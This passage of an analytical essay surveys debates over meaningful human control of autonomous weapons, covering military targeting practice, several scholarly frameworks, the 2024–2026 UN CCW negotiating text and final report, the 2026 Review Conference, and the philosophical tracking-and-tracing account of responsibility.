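| Target | Somebody has to consider law, civilian harm and risk to friendly forces | The planners, who have already done so |
| Engage | The computer suggests a moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb steers itself | The pilot, on the computer's cue |
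| Assess | The pilot reports the strike, often without a clear view of the damage | The pilot, with later information from others |

The pilot does not gather intelligence on the target or analyse the law between finding the compound and assessing the damage. When the risk to civilians is low, tactical commanders may let the pilot strike without requesting final approval. Like Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, this one ends by pressing a switch on a computer's cue. Ekelhof admits that it is debatable whether that is an informed decision.

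She thinks it is better to ask how the military organisation ensures control over critical targeting decisions. Her answer is "distributed control", in which many people, and sometimes machines, each make part of the decision at different stages. Some of the most important decisions come before anyone has chosen a weapon, so a rule about the relation between weapon and operator would not cover them. She also warns that regulation based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

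The case is good evidence against any version that expects the last operator to know everything. It is less representative of the missions for which autonomy is most attractive, because the compound is a "deliberate" target, which staff had time to study. In "dynamic" targeting, where targets appear unexpectedly or are located too late to plan for, Ekelhof reports that a pilot may receive as little information as possible and may not know the type of target. She accepts that the pilot's role in keeping the strike lawful may then be very different. Control is still distributed, but everyone involved has had less time to exercise it well.

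### Developers and planners as controllers

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, extends this reasoning back to the weapon's design in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. She imagines a Reaper drone with AI that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests its operator's permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and two seconds later the drone fires without approval, killing six noncombatants.

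Trabucco wants questions about meaningful human control to cover the developers as well as the operator, and also the campaign planner who brings a drone into an area and authorises it to strike in remote places. She divides a weapon's life into three stages. Developers choose the type of system, set the limits on its behaviour and prepare it for surprises. Operational planners decide whether to use it in a given environment. A desert or the open sea is far less dangerous for civilians than a city. Tactical planners and operators then handle the engagement, and their supervision depends on earlier choices about the interface. For example, an operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be an enemy may react differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is not.

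Trabucco looks beyond the operator because people are poorly suited to supervision. A swarm may act too quickly for anyone to follow, and a supervisor may get bored and stop paying attention to a weapon that waits for hours. She also criticises Article 36's three original requirements, arguing that the law already obliges attackers to gather information, that requiring a human action gives up the speed of autonomy, and that accountability comes after the event and does not change what the machine does. The last criticism is hasty. Roff and Moyes had argued that people who expect to answer for a weapon behave differently beforehand, and those people include the ones who set its limits.

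In Trabucco's own example, the life-cycle view helps to find the mistake. Somebody built or accepted a drone that treats silence as permission, and a different default would have saved six lives no matter how long the operator took to decide. Trabucco rejects both the idea that control belongs to one stage and the idea that all the stages together add up to it. She identifies people who can influence a weapon, but she does not say how much control at which stage would be enough.

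American policy also limits the developer's role as a controller. The June 2026 memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes the dispute that preceded the memorandum. The AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. A developer may therefore shape what a weapon can do, but the chain of command decides whether to use it.

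### Kwik's framework and the person who deploys the weapon

The life-cycle view risks spreading control so widely that no particular person has to know anything. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, focuses more on the people who use the weapon. He combines the common ground among earlier proposals into a framework with five main parts: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability.

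The parts depend on one another. Suppose a commander wants to use a munition that homes in on warm engines near a farming village. Awareness means knowing how the sensor works and that farmers are out with tractors. That knowledge informs weaponeering, the choice of a suitable weapon for the target, and might lead the commander to pick a different munition. It also informs context control, such as confining the munition to one stretch of road and to the hours when the tractors are parked. With awareness and these limits, the commander can predict what the munition will probably hit, which makes it fair to hold them accountable for the result.

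Kwik starts with awareness because he holds that control depends first on knowledge of the weapon. He lists three ways a user can lose this awareness. The user may be poorly trained or misunderstand how the system decides, may trust the machine too much (automation bias), or may know the machine well but lack information about where it operates. The framework also explains how a responsibility gap can arise, since a person who could not foresee what a weapon would attack may lack the knowledge or intent that criminal liability requires.

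This gives a commander something close to a checklist, which is more guidance than the word "appropriate" provides, but it leaves open how accurate the prediction has to be. It is also harder to apply when control is distributed as Ekelhof describes. One officer may choose the munition while another knows about the tractors, and that knowledge helps only if it reaches somebody who can act on it.

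### Certification instead of control

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, drew a different conclusion from human weakness and in 2019 proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. Her earlier research, on which Kwik draws, examined how people under time pressure trust computer advice too readily. If people are often the unreliable part, keeping a person in control of every attack may keep the source of the errors in place. Under her proposal, there would have to be evidence that a weapon performs its task well enough before anyone uses it, and qualified people would take responsibility for approving the weapon and its use. Aviation works somewhat like this, with approval for aircraft types and licences for pilots.

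Directive 3000.09 already contains part of this idea in its tests, training rules and senior approvals. Certification would make the standard easier to check, because testers can measure how often a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank but not whether a commander's control was "meaningful". However, a certificate is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles the battlefield. The directive calls for a new review after substantial changes in the expected countermeasures or the environment, but in a war an enemy may change tactics faster than three senior officials can meet to review the weapon. Some judgements may also be impossible to test. Testers can score target recognition against known answers, but they have no such answers for proportionality if Article 36 is right that nobody can state where civilian harm outweighs military advantage.

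### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose dropping the word "control". They start from a distinction in Australian military doctrine. Command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out their orders. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. The practice has roots in the Prussian army, and NATO now treats it as its overall philosophy of command.

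Under meaningful human command, a machine could be one of these subordinates. A commander might order a group of drones to keep enemy vehicles off a bridge until dawn and to stay clear of the village beside it. The drones would decide where to patrol and when to act, within those bounds. The same paper credits the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives", which set out beforehand what an autonomous system may do in different situations. She modelled them on the advance care directives that patients write about their future treatment.

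Hepworth and colleagues give two main practical reasons for the change. First, an enemy will try to jam radio links, so a weapon that needs constant supervision may become useless when it is most needed. With this point they answer UNIDIR's old question about jammed links. Second, a force that needs a person to direct each step loses the speed for which it adopted AI. They also see a contradiction in building autonomous machines and then restricting them until they are hardly autonomous.

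Some of the disagreement, however, comes from their definition of meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. That definition fits the stricter versions, such as ICRAC's, but not those of Horowitz and Scharre, who deliberately allowed for missiles that nobody can recall, or Roff and Moyes, who allowed another system to intervene. A well-informed commander who sets tight bounds could satisfy both of those versions without the concept being renamed.

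The comparison with a human subordinate is too weak to support the argument. Hepworth and colleagues themselves compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do. They judge that machines can accept risk and be competent, but that mutual trust does not apply to them, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only in part. Yet Australian doctrine holds that mission command is impossible without the commander's intent. A lieutenant who finds refugees on the bridge will probably see that the order no longer makes sense, but a drone may not. Hepworth and colleagues accept that misinterpretation is more likely in complex surroundings.

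Command also does not close the responsibility gap as easily as Hepworth and colleagues claim. They argue that there is always a chain of responsibility because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. But the people in that chain may each have acted reasonably on what they knew. Identifying who made the decisions does not settle whether any of them could have foreseen the harm, and on Kwik's account, being able to foresee it is what makes it fair to hold them accountable.

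### Whether anyone has judged the target

Campaigners object that, under most of these military versions, an army can meet the standard without anyone having judged the target the weapon hits, because good design, testing, planning and orders can all be complete before the weapon finds it. For example, if drones are sent to hunt radars across a province, the engineers, officials and general may all have done their jobs properly without any of them considering a radar beside a school where families are sheltering.

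The military reply is, first, that Ekelhof's pilot did not judge the target either, on a mission that armed forces regard as routine. People also have the time, lawyers and data during planning, so an extra decision by a hurried operator may add little. The directive also requires a weapon to stay within the commander's intended time and area. If it cannot, it must break off or request human input. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that he could foresee AI determining what to hit. According to AP, he added that people must have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

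The comparison with the pilot does not fully answer the objection. In Ekelhof's mission, the judgement was shared among several people outside the cockpit, who had examined that particular compound and decided that it was a lawful target. With the drones, people have approved a type of object and an area, but the machine chooses the object, so nobody has judged whether that particular object is a lawful target.

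The point about planning is stronger, but how strong depends on the target. A fixed compound will probably be much the same a few hours after the lawyers have reviewed it. Vehicles and the civilians around them move, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini had criticised the Dutch approach. The directive's limits on time and area could keep the planners' judgement from going out of date if they were tight enough. But the directive ties those limits to the commander's intentions and sets no maximum, so a weapon that searches one road for ten minutes and one that searches a province for two weeks can both comply.

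## The UN negotiating text on human judgement and control, 2024 to 2026

At the UN, the CCW's expert group works by consensus, so governments that want a binding treaty have to agree on one text with governments that think existing law and their own policies are enough. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states argued over it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) dates one early version to 26 November 2024. The group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let states put off deciding whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidance.

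### Two vocabularies in one phrase

The draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" is the American directive's word, and "appropriate" is also American. "Context" reflects the US government's argument for keeping the level of judgement flexible. "Control" is Article 36's word. The draft left out "meaningful", which the campaigners had wanted, but they got "control" into a text that the United States was helping to draft.

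The draft text paired "judgement" with "control" without settling how the two fit together. In 2025, when the phrase was already in the draft, the chair asked delegations whether it meant accepting that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists this among his questions, along with which features of the context should decide how much human involvement a weapon needs and when.

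### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), in its version of 18 December 2025, shows the compromise in some detail. It has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Box III contains the rules on using these weapons, some of which are prohibitions. For example, armed forces may not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires in the circumstances.

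Under paragraph 6 of Box III, context-appropriate human judgement and control is "needed to ensure" that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. This treats human control as a means of obeying the law, whereas some of its supporters wanted it to be a separate principle. Still, a government that accepts the word "needed" would find it hard to argue that a sufficiently good machine would comply with the law by itself.

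Paragraph 7 lists five measures by which states should ensure this judgement and control. The earlier example of drones sent to hunt enemy radars across a province for two weeks gives an idea of what they would require:

- **Chain of command.** The drones must operate under a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, particularly those raised by the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and ethical considerations must receive due regard. An officer would have to think about what it means to let the drones choose, though not necessarily about each radar.
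- **Anticipated effects and limits on scale.** The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately. They do this partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the drones can carry out on their own.
- **No self-modification.** The drones cannot significantly change their mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. They could not start attacking radio masts because they had learned that masts often stand near radars.
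- **Deactivation.** Someone must be able to switch the drones off in time, "and/or" the drones must have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them. A drone that nobody can reach by radio could therefore comply if it shuts itself down.
- **Defined perimeter.** The drones must stay within a set area and attack only military objects. Read literally, this excludes soldiers as targets.

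The second measure matters most for the two-week mission. Directive 3000.09 ties a weapon's time and area of operation to the commander's intentions, while the December draft ties them to what the people responsible can anticipate. The draft's standard is harder to meet over two weeks, and it is close to Article 36's reason for demanding control over each attack.

The rule is still soft, because states "should" take the measures, whereas the prohibitions earlier in Box III are absolute. The draft also sets no maximum duration, area or number of engagements. The group's consensus was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

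### The order of the words

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the main sentence apparently no longer included "context-appropriate". China quoted the earlier wording as a need for "human judgment and control", and the chair's latest proposal put context in a separate paragraph covering the operational setting and the weapon's characteristics. He also proposed reordering the phrase as "control and human judgment".

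Delegates spent much of an afternoon on this apparently minor change, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records their reasons. Israel supported the change because treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept encourages people to read it as ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising every stage. The United Kingdom argued that armed forces use many kinds of control, and that control by a human is only one of them. In its view, the legally important point is that a human makes the judgement and that measures of control then give effect to it.

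Norway was sceptical of the change and called even the old phrase a major concession. It wanted "human control" because people have to interpret the law, apply it to the facts and then be able to make the weapon act on their conclusions. Pakistan worried that attaching "human" only to "judgment" could lead a reader to conclude that a machine might control itself. In its statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked states to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

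Pakistan's worry seems overdone, because in the chair's next sentence human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece accepted the new order for that reason. The rest of the chair's sentence was the more serious problem.

### Whether control lasts after launch

Under the chair's proposal, human beings could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected to "provided" because a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith before launch that a weapon would comply, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway similarly argued that a judgement before activation may sometimes be enough, but that the law also requires constant care to spare civilians, and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change.

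Israel disliked the same clause for the opposite reason. It feared that readers would think the clause required a human determination for each specific use, and it wanted to delete the reference to a determination and keep only the result, compliance with IHL.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which no person can abort the attack, and added that an autonomous weapon's software might still be able to.

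Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control. If the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. This works fairly well for air defence. A battery that shoots down ten rockets over an empty field raises no new legal question between the third rocket and the fourth, so nobody needs to intervene. During a two-week drone mission, however, families may well move in beside a radar, and somebody then has to reassess the attack and be able to stop it. If the drones are out of contact, the mission has to be shorter.

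Pakistan noted that the sides were closer than they seemed. The United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan described the remaining difference as one between care and capacity. Care is a standard of conduct that a diligent commander can meet even with a weapon that nobody can restrain, while capacity is an ability to act, which depends on the weapon and how the force uses it.

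### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC took a position between the campaigners and the military powers on this point. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It argued that the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. This position keeps Article 36's focus on the individual attack and drops any suggestion that a person must operate the weapon directly.

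To put this into practice, the ICRC proposed two layers of rules, under which states would prohibit the weapons that make control and judgement hardest and restrict all the others. Anews reports that after the Review Conference in November, the ICRC said it wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

For the second layer, the ICRC treated the four measures now in the chair's draft as a minimum. The draft no longer contained the separate rule on a perimeter and military objects. The ICRC wanted to bring back an older restriction to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a school is normally a civilian object that becomes a military objective by use if soldiers turn it into a barracks, and stops being one when they leave. A weapon that attacks only tanks is therefore much less likely to hit something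 that has become protected since the planners last checked.

The ICRC also asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had deleted. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway said the limit was useful in practice because, if a weapon can attack only a few times before someone has to authorise it again, its behaviour stays closer to what the commander had in mind when activating it.

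States disagreed even more about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC held that all of them applied to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied, and that they were already so general that any dilution would make them meaningless. Bangladesh wanted clear obligations. Israel regarded the measures as practical tools that armed forces might use where appropriate, and Canada did not believe they were cumulative obligations. The chair's introductory wording left this question open, and Norway called it "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

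### The final report

The group suspended its deadline on the evening of 4 September and finished early the next morning. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports that 128 countries supported the group's final report. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

The report's main requirement no longer seems to include "context-appropriate". When in den Bosch presented the report to a meeting preparing the Review Conference, he described a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said the report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, and lists related measures. Türkiye had used the same words for the requirement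 on the last day of the September session. The report therefore appears to use the inverted order, although Human Rights Watch still paraphrases it as "human control and judgment".

Austria's statement at the preparatory meeting partly supported Human Rights Watch's account that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on late cuts. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

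One cut removed the references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take its rules into account when designing and developing weapons as well as when using them, so it would have covered an engineer deciding whether a drone may attack if its operator doesn't respond. The final report still extends beyond the battlefield, because the chair described measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle. But a state that opposes outside rules for its laboratories and arms industry now has less reason to object to the text.

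The report also lost its reference to ethical considerations. Israel had argued that combining legal and ethical assessment with the chain of command was confusing, and wanted to keep only the reference to the chain of command. The cut is small, but it matters to campaigners because Article 36's moral case for a human in each attack did not depend on whether machines could learn to comply with IHL, and a text that mentions only legal compliance leaves that case out.

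Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also cut. These words are not in the December 2025 draft, but they were in the version that states debated in the final session, where Mexico welcomed the "introduction" of three of them as a foundation for meaningful human control, according to another United Nations transcript. Cutting them therefore returned the text roughly to where it had been in December. In den Bosch also described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with the deleted terms. It probably sets a lower standard for the machine, though, since an operator may understand from tests what a weapon tends to do and still be unable to find out why it selected a particular lorry.

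Human Rights Watch reports that the text now covers only international humanitarian law and no longer all international law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is somewhat broader than humanitarian law alone. It resembles an American proposal from the last session. Norway thought that proposal meant much the same as the wording it replaced, because it would still include any human rights law that applies in armed conflict.

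### What the states put on record

Before the adoption, Türkiye asked for its understanding of the text to go on the record. It joined the consensus on condition that the elements created no new legal obligations. It takes "must" in the report to restate duties that each state already has under its own treaties. This matters to Türkiye because it is not a party to the 1977 protocol on which Article 36 based its argument. Türkiye also understands the references to control and human judgement to set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

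Türkiye's statement does not change the text for other states. The ICRC had also denied that control over effects was a new rule, but the two may still disagree about what the existing rules require. The ICRC holds that existing law already obliges people to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects in each attack, so the text spells out a demanding duty. Türkiye sees the wording as adding nothing to what a state has already accepted.

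The chair also recorded an understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets" in the definition of these weapons. The phrase's vagueness had already caused trouble in Directive 3000.09's definition of semi-autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told states that it refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the machine picks the objects within it, the weapon remains within the definition. The drones are therefore still autonomous if they are ordered to attack "radars". No delegation objected when he invited comments. His reading isn't binding, but it settles a practical question that a decade of argument over adjectives had not addressed.

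### A phrase with some agreed meaning

Nobody in the September debate asked for constant direct human control of every weapon. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC, which were among those pressing for the stronger text, all said they were not seeking it. Participants also broadly accepted that people can exercise some control before launch and that the purpose of control is to keep attacks lawful. So the states agreed on part of what human control means, mostly the part that armed forces had wanted clarified.

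States disagreed on whether somebody must still be able to restrain the weapon later, and on whether the measures are duties. A government's preferred phrase was also a poor guide to the rules it would accept. China defended human control as the core of the provision and supported the older word order, but it found the limits on duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. Russia also called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but said that each state should decide on its forms and methods, which would let a state accept the phrase in full without changing its weapons.

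Ukraine's delegate said that control and judgement were still not fully defined. He said that leaving out a definition can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should adopt it "with our eyes open". He wanted to keep the criterion of anticipated effects because some actors could exploit an undefined term.

That seems the right way to judge the compromise, because the phrase alone constrains very little. A limit on the number of engagements or a ban on self-modification constrains much more, because an outsider could at least ask whether a weapon has one. The limits on self-modification seem to have survived, since Türkiye took care to record that they leave room for functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters a human has authorised.

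### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Under the convention's consensus rule, however, a few governments could still block a mandate.

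Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). Negotiators compromised on a two-year mandate that left the instrument's legal nature undecided.

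Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the parties agreed to "develop" a pact as a compromise, because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Other accounts give the agreed verb as "elaborate".

Russia had set out its reasons at the preparatory meeting. It held that IHL already applies fully to these weapons, that nobody had given a convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm attacks cause. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. The Los Angeles Times gives another motive, that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want more freedom to build the weapons.

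The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds argued for a treaty on the moral ground that letting an algorithm determine who dies is wrong, however good the technology becomes. She also argued that a commander must remain accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said that some autonomous weapons are likely to spread to armed groups and criminals during the delay because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy to buy or build.

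Austria also argued that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation of the law. The September debate gives this argument good support, because some governments took the same few words to mean a lasting ability to restrain a weapon, while others took them to mean a careful decision before launch. A binding treaty that simply copied the sentence would not resolve the difference, but would make it matter more, because a government accused of breaking the rule would have to defend its reading. Under voluntary guidance, governments could keep their different readings indefinitely.

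The experts have until 2028. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference said their talks would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. To do that, they will have to return to the questions the September report left open, and any government can still withhold its consent.

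## The philosophical account: tracking and tracing

In the UN talks, states disagreed most about whether somebody must still be able to restrain a weapon after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, had already taken a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They asked what must be true of a machine, and of the people around it, for one of those people to be morally responsible for what it does. In their account, the power to intervene matters only as far as it contributes to that responsibility.

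Like Article 36, they thought that a person in the loop may control very little. They added that someone whose actions do affect the outcome may still misjudge what the machine can do. They also thought that a government's declaration that an officer is responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce if the officer lacked the knowledge and intention that criminal courts usually require.

### Guidance control

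Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory of human free will and responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) explains the theory's main distinction with the example of a driver who wants to turn right and steers right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. He still guides the car to the right, and the fault plays no part in it. Fischer calls what this driver has "guidance control", and calls the power to do otherwise, which the driver lacks, "regulative control". He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. If the driver had turned right in order to hit someone, he could hardly excuse himself by citing a fault that made no difference.

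A person has guidance control over an act when the mechanism that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the act comes about, such as ordinary deliberation.

The theory focuses on the mechanism because a person's circumstances can block a response that their deliberation would otherwise have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Frank Zappa plays the banjo while a demon, Jerry Garcia, stands ready to manipulate him into continuing if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa would normally stop if Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar instead, but with the demon there he can't. The demon never has to act. Zappa plays because of his own deliberation, which would have responded to a request from Hendrix if the demon were absent. He therefore plays freely, even though he could not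 have stopped.

The mechanism must lead the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but it does not have to respond to every reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees somebody in the street in need of rescue. She knows she should help, but her phobia makes it extremely difficult to go outside, so her mechanism fails the first condition.

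The second condition deals with hypnosis and brainwashing. A manipulated person may respond to reasons quite well, but through a mechanism that someone else put there. For Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing, on appropriate evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally, for instance with blame. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept responsibility for the outcome, because they chose that way of deciding.

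Critics of the theory reply that a clever enough manipulator could give someone a mechanism that passes such tests, and that the person would still not be acting freely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in that debate and treat guidance control as a promising starting point, whatever its merits as a general theory of responsibility. It suits them because it does not base responsibility on a uniquely human power to act independently of ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on such a power, delegating a decision to a machine might automatically remove responsibility.

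They then count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, which is their boldest step. They support this with work in the philosophy of mind that treats tools as extensions of a person's thinking. A commander's mechanism could then include a weapon's sensors and software, as well as the engineers and officers who shaped it. Fischer and Ravizza had mainly considered one person's mind. In the extended version, the person whose reasons guide the machine need not be the person who takes responsibility for it, and some of the later criticism starts from this difference.

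### Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant reasons

The first condition adapts reasons-responsiveness. A decision-making system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how much software or hardware separates people from the effects. The system includes the machine, its human operators and their interfaces.

"Respond" has a fairly exact meaning here, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false, and would have held it had it been true. Applied to a weapon that checks for children at a target, this gives two conditionals:

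- If no children were present, the system would not report children.
- If children were present, the system would report them.

Both are about what would happen if the facts were different, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it was tracking snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a munition that has only ever hit tanks may have been tracking warm engines.

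The tracking condition requires a system to get the facts right and to act on the moral reasons of the relevant people, changing its behaviour when those reasons change. Suppose the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children. The commander may then have a reason to attack that she did not have before, and a system that tracks her reasons would take account of it. Probabilistic software can meet the condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable its responses must be for a particular purpose.

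Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. It tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that nobody has told.

The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must work out whose reasons count case by case, from the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. An automated car, for example, should follow the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes unwritten customs of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. A control that lets an impatient driver break the speed limit could therefore make tracking worse, even though it gives the driver more power over the car.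 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged such reasons on a scale by their distance from the act.

The condition can be used in many fields because it leaves open which norms a system should follow, but much of the argument then shifts to those norms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it, because they disagree about which norms the car should follow.

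Designers can also improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Kwik's "context control" applies a similar idea to weapons.

### Tracing: somebody must understand the system and their own position

The second condition, tracing, adapts ownership. It starts from the common idea that people can be responsible for something they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving.

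When a machine is involved, responsibility can trace back to people other than its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft systems that automatically steer away from a collision. Pilots should normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency, but they have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do in flight. A pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a later accident that they could no longer prevent. If the pilot did everything properly but relied on bad work by an engineer or inspector, responsibility may trace back to that person.

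The condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who has two kinds of understanding:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

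These correspond closely to Fischer's account of taking responsibility, in which people see that their choices have effects and that others may judge them for those effects. But the words "in a position to" weaken the requirement. Fischer requires people to actually hold these beliefs, whereas a commander with a weapon's manual and time to read it might count as in a position to understand the weapon without having read the manual. This may be deliberate, since otherwise a commander could escape responsibility by staying ignorant. The weaker requirement fits less well with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's later warning that a system may be out of control if commanders do not feel that its actions are their own.

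The same person must have both kinds of understanding. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap here, even though nobody intends to misuse the weapon and the group as a whole has all the knowledge it needs. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, said that no one person needs to know everything. Distributed control, as Ekelhof describes it, is compatible with tracing only if at least one person has all the relevant knowledge.

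Tracing is therefore useful before any accident, because it requires someone in the chain to be able and motivated to prevent harm. This makes training and licensing part of the design.

### A machine nobody can stop and a machine with a supervisor

Surprisingly, a weapon that nobody can stop once it is switched on could meet both conditions. An example is a battery that is switched on for the night to shoot down rockets over an uninhabited desert. It fires only at objects with the speed and path of a rocket, and realistic tests have shown that it holds fire when an aircraft crosses the area. The officer who switches it on knows the test results and the remaining risks, and knows that she will have to answer for a mistake. The battery could meet the tracking condition because it would behave differently if the relevant facts were different, and the tracing condition because its behaviour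 traces back to an officer who understands both the system and her responsibility for it.

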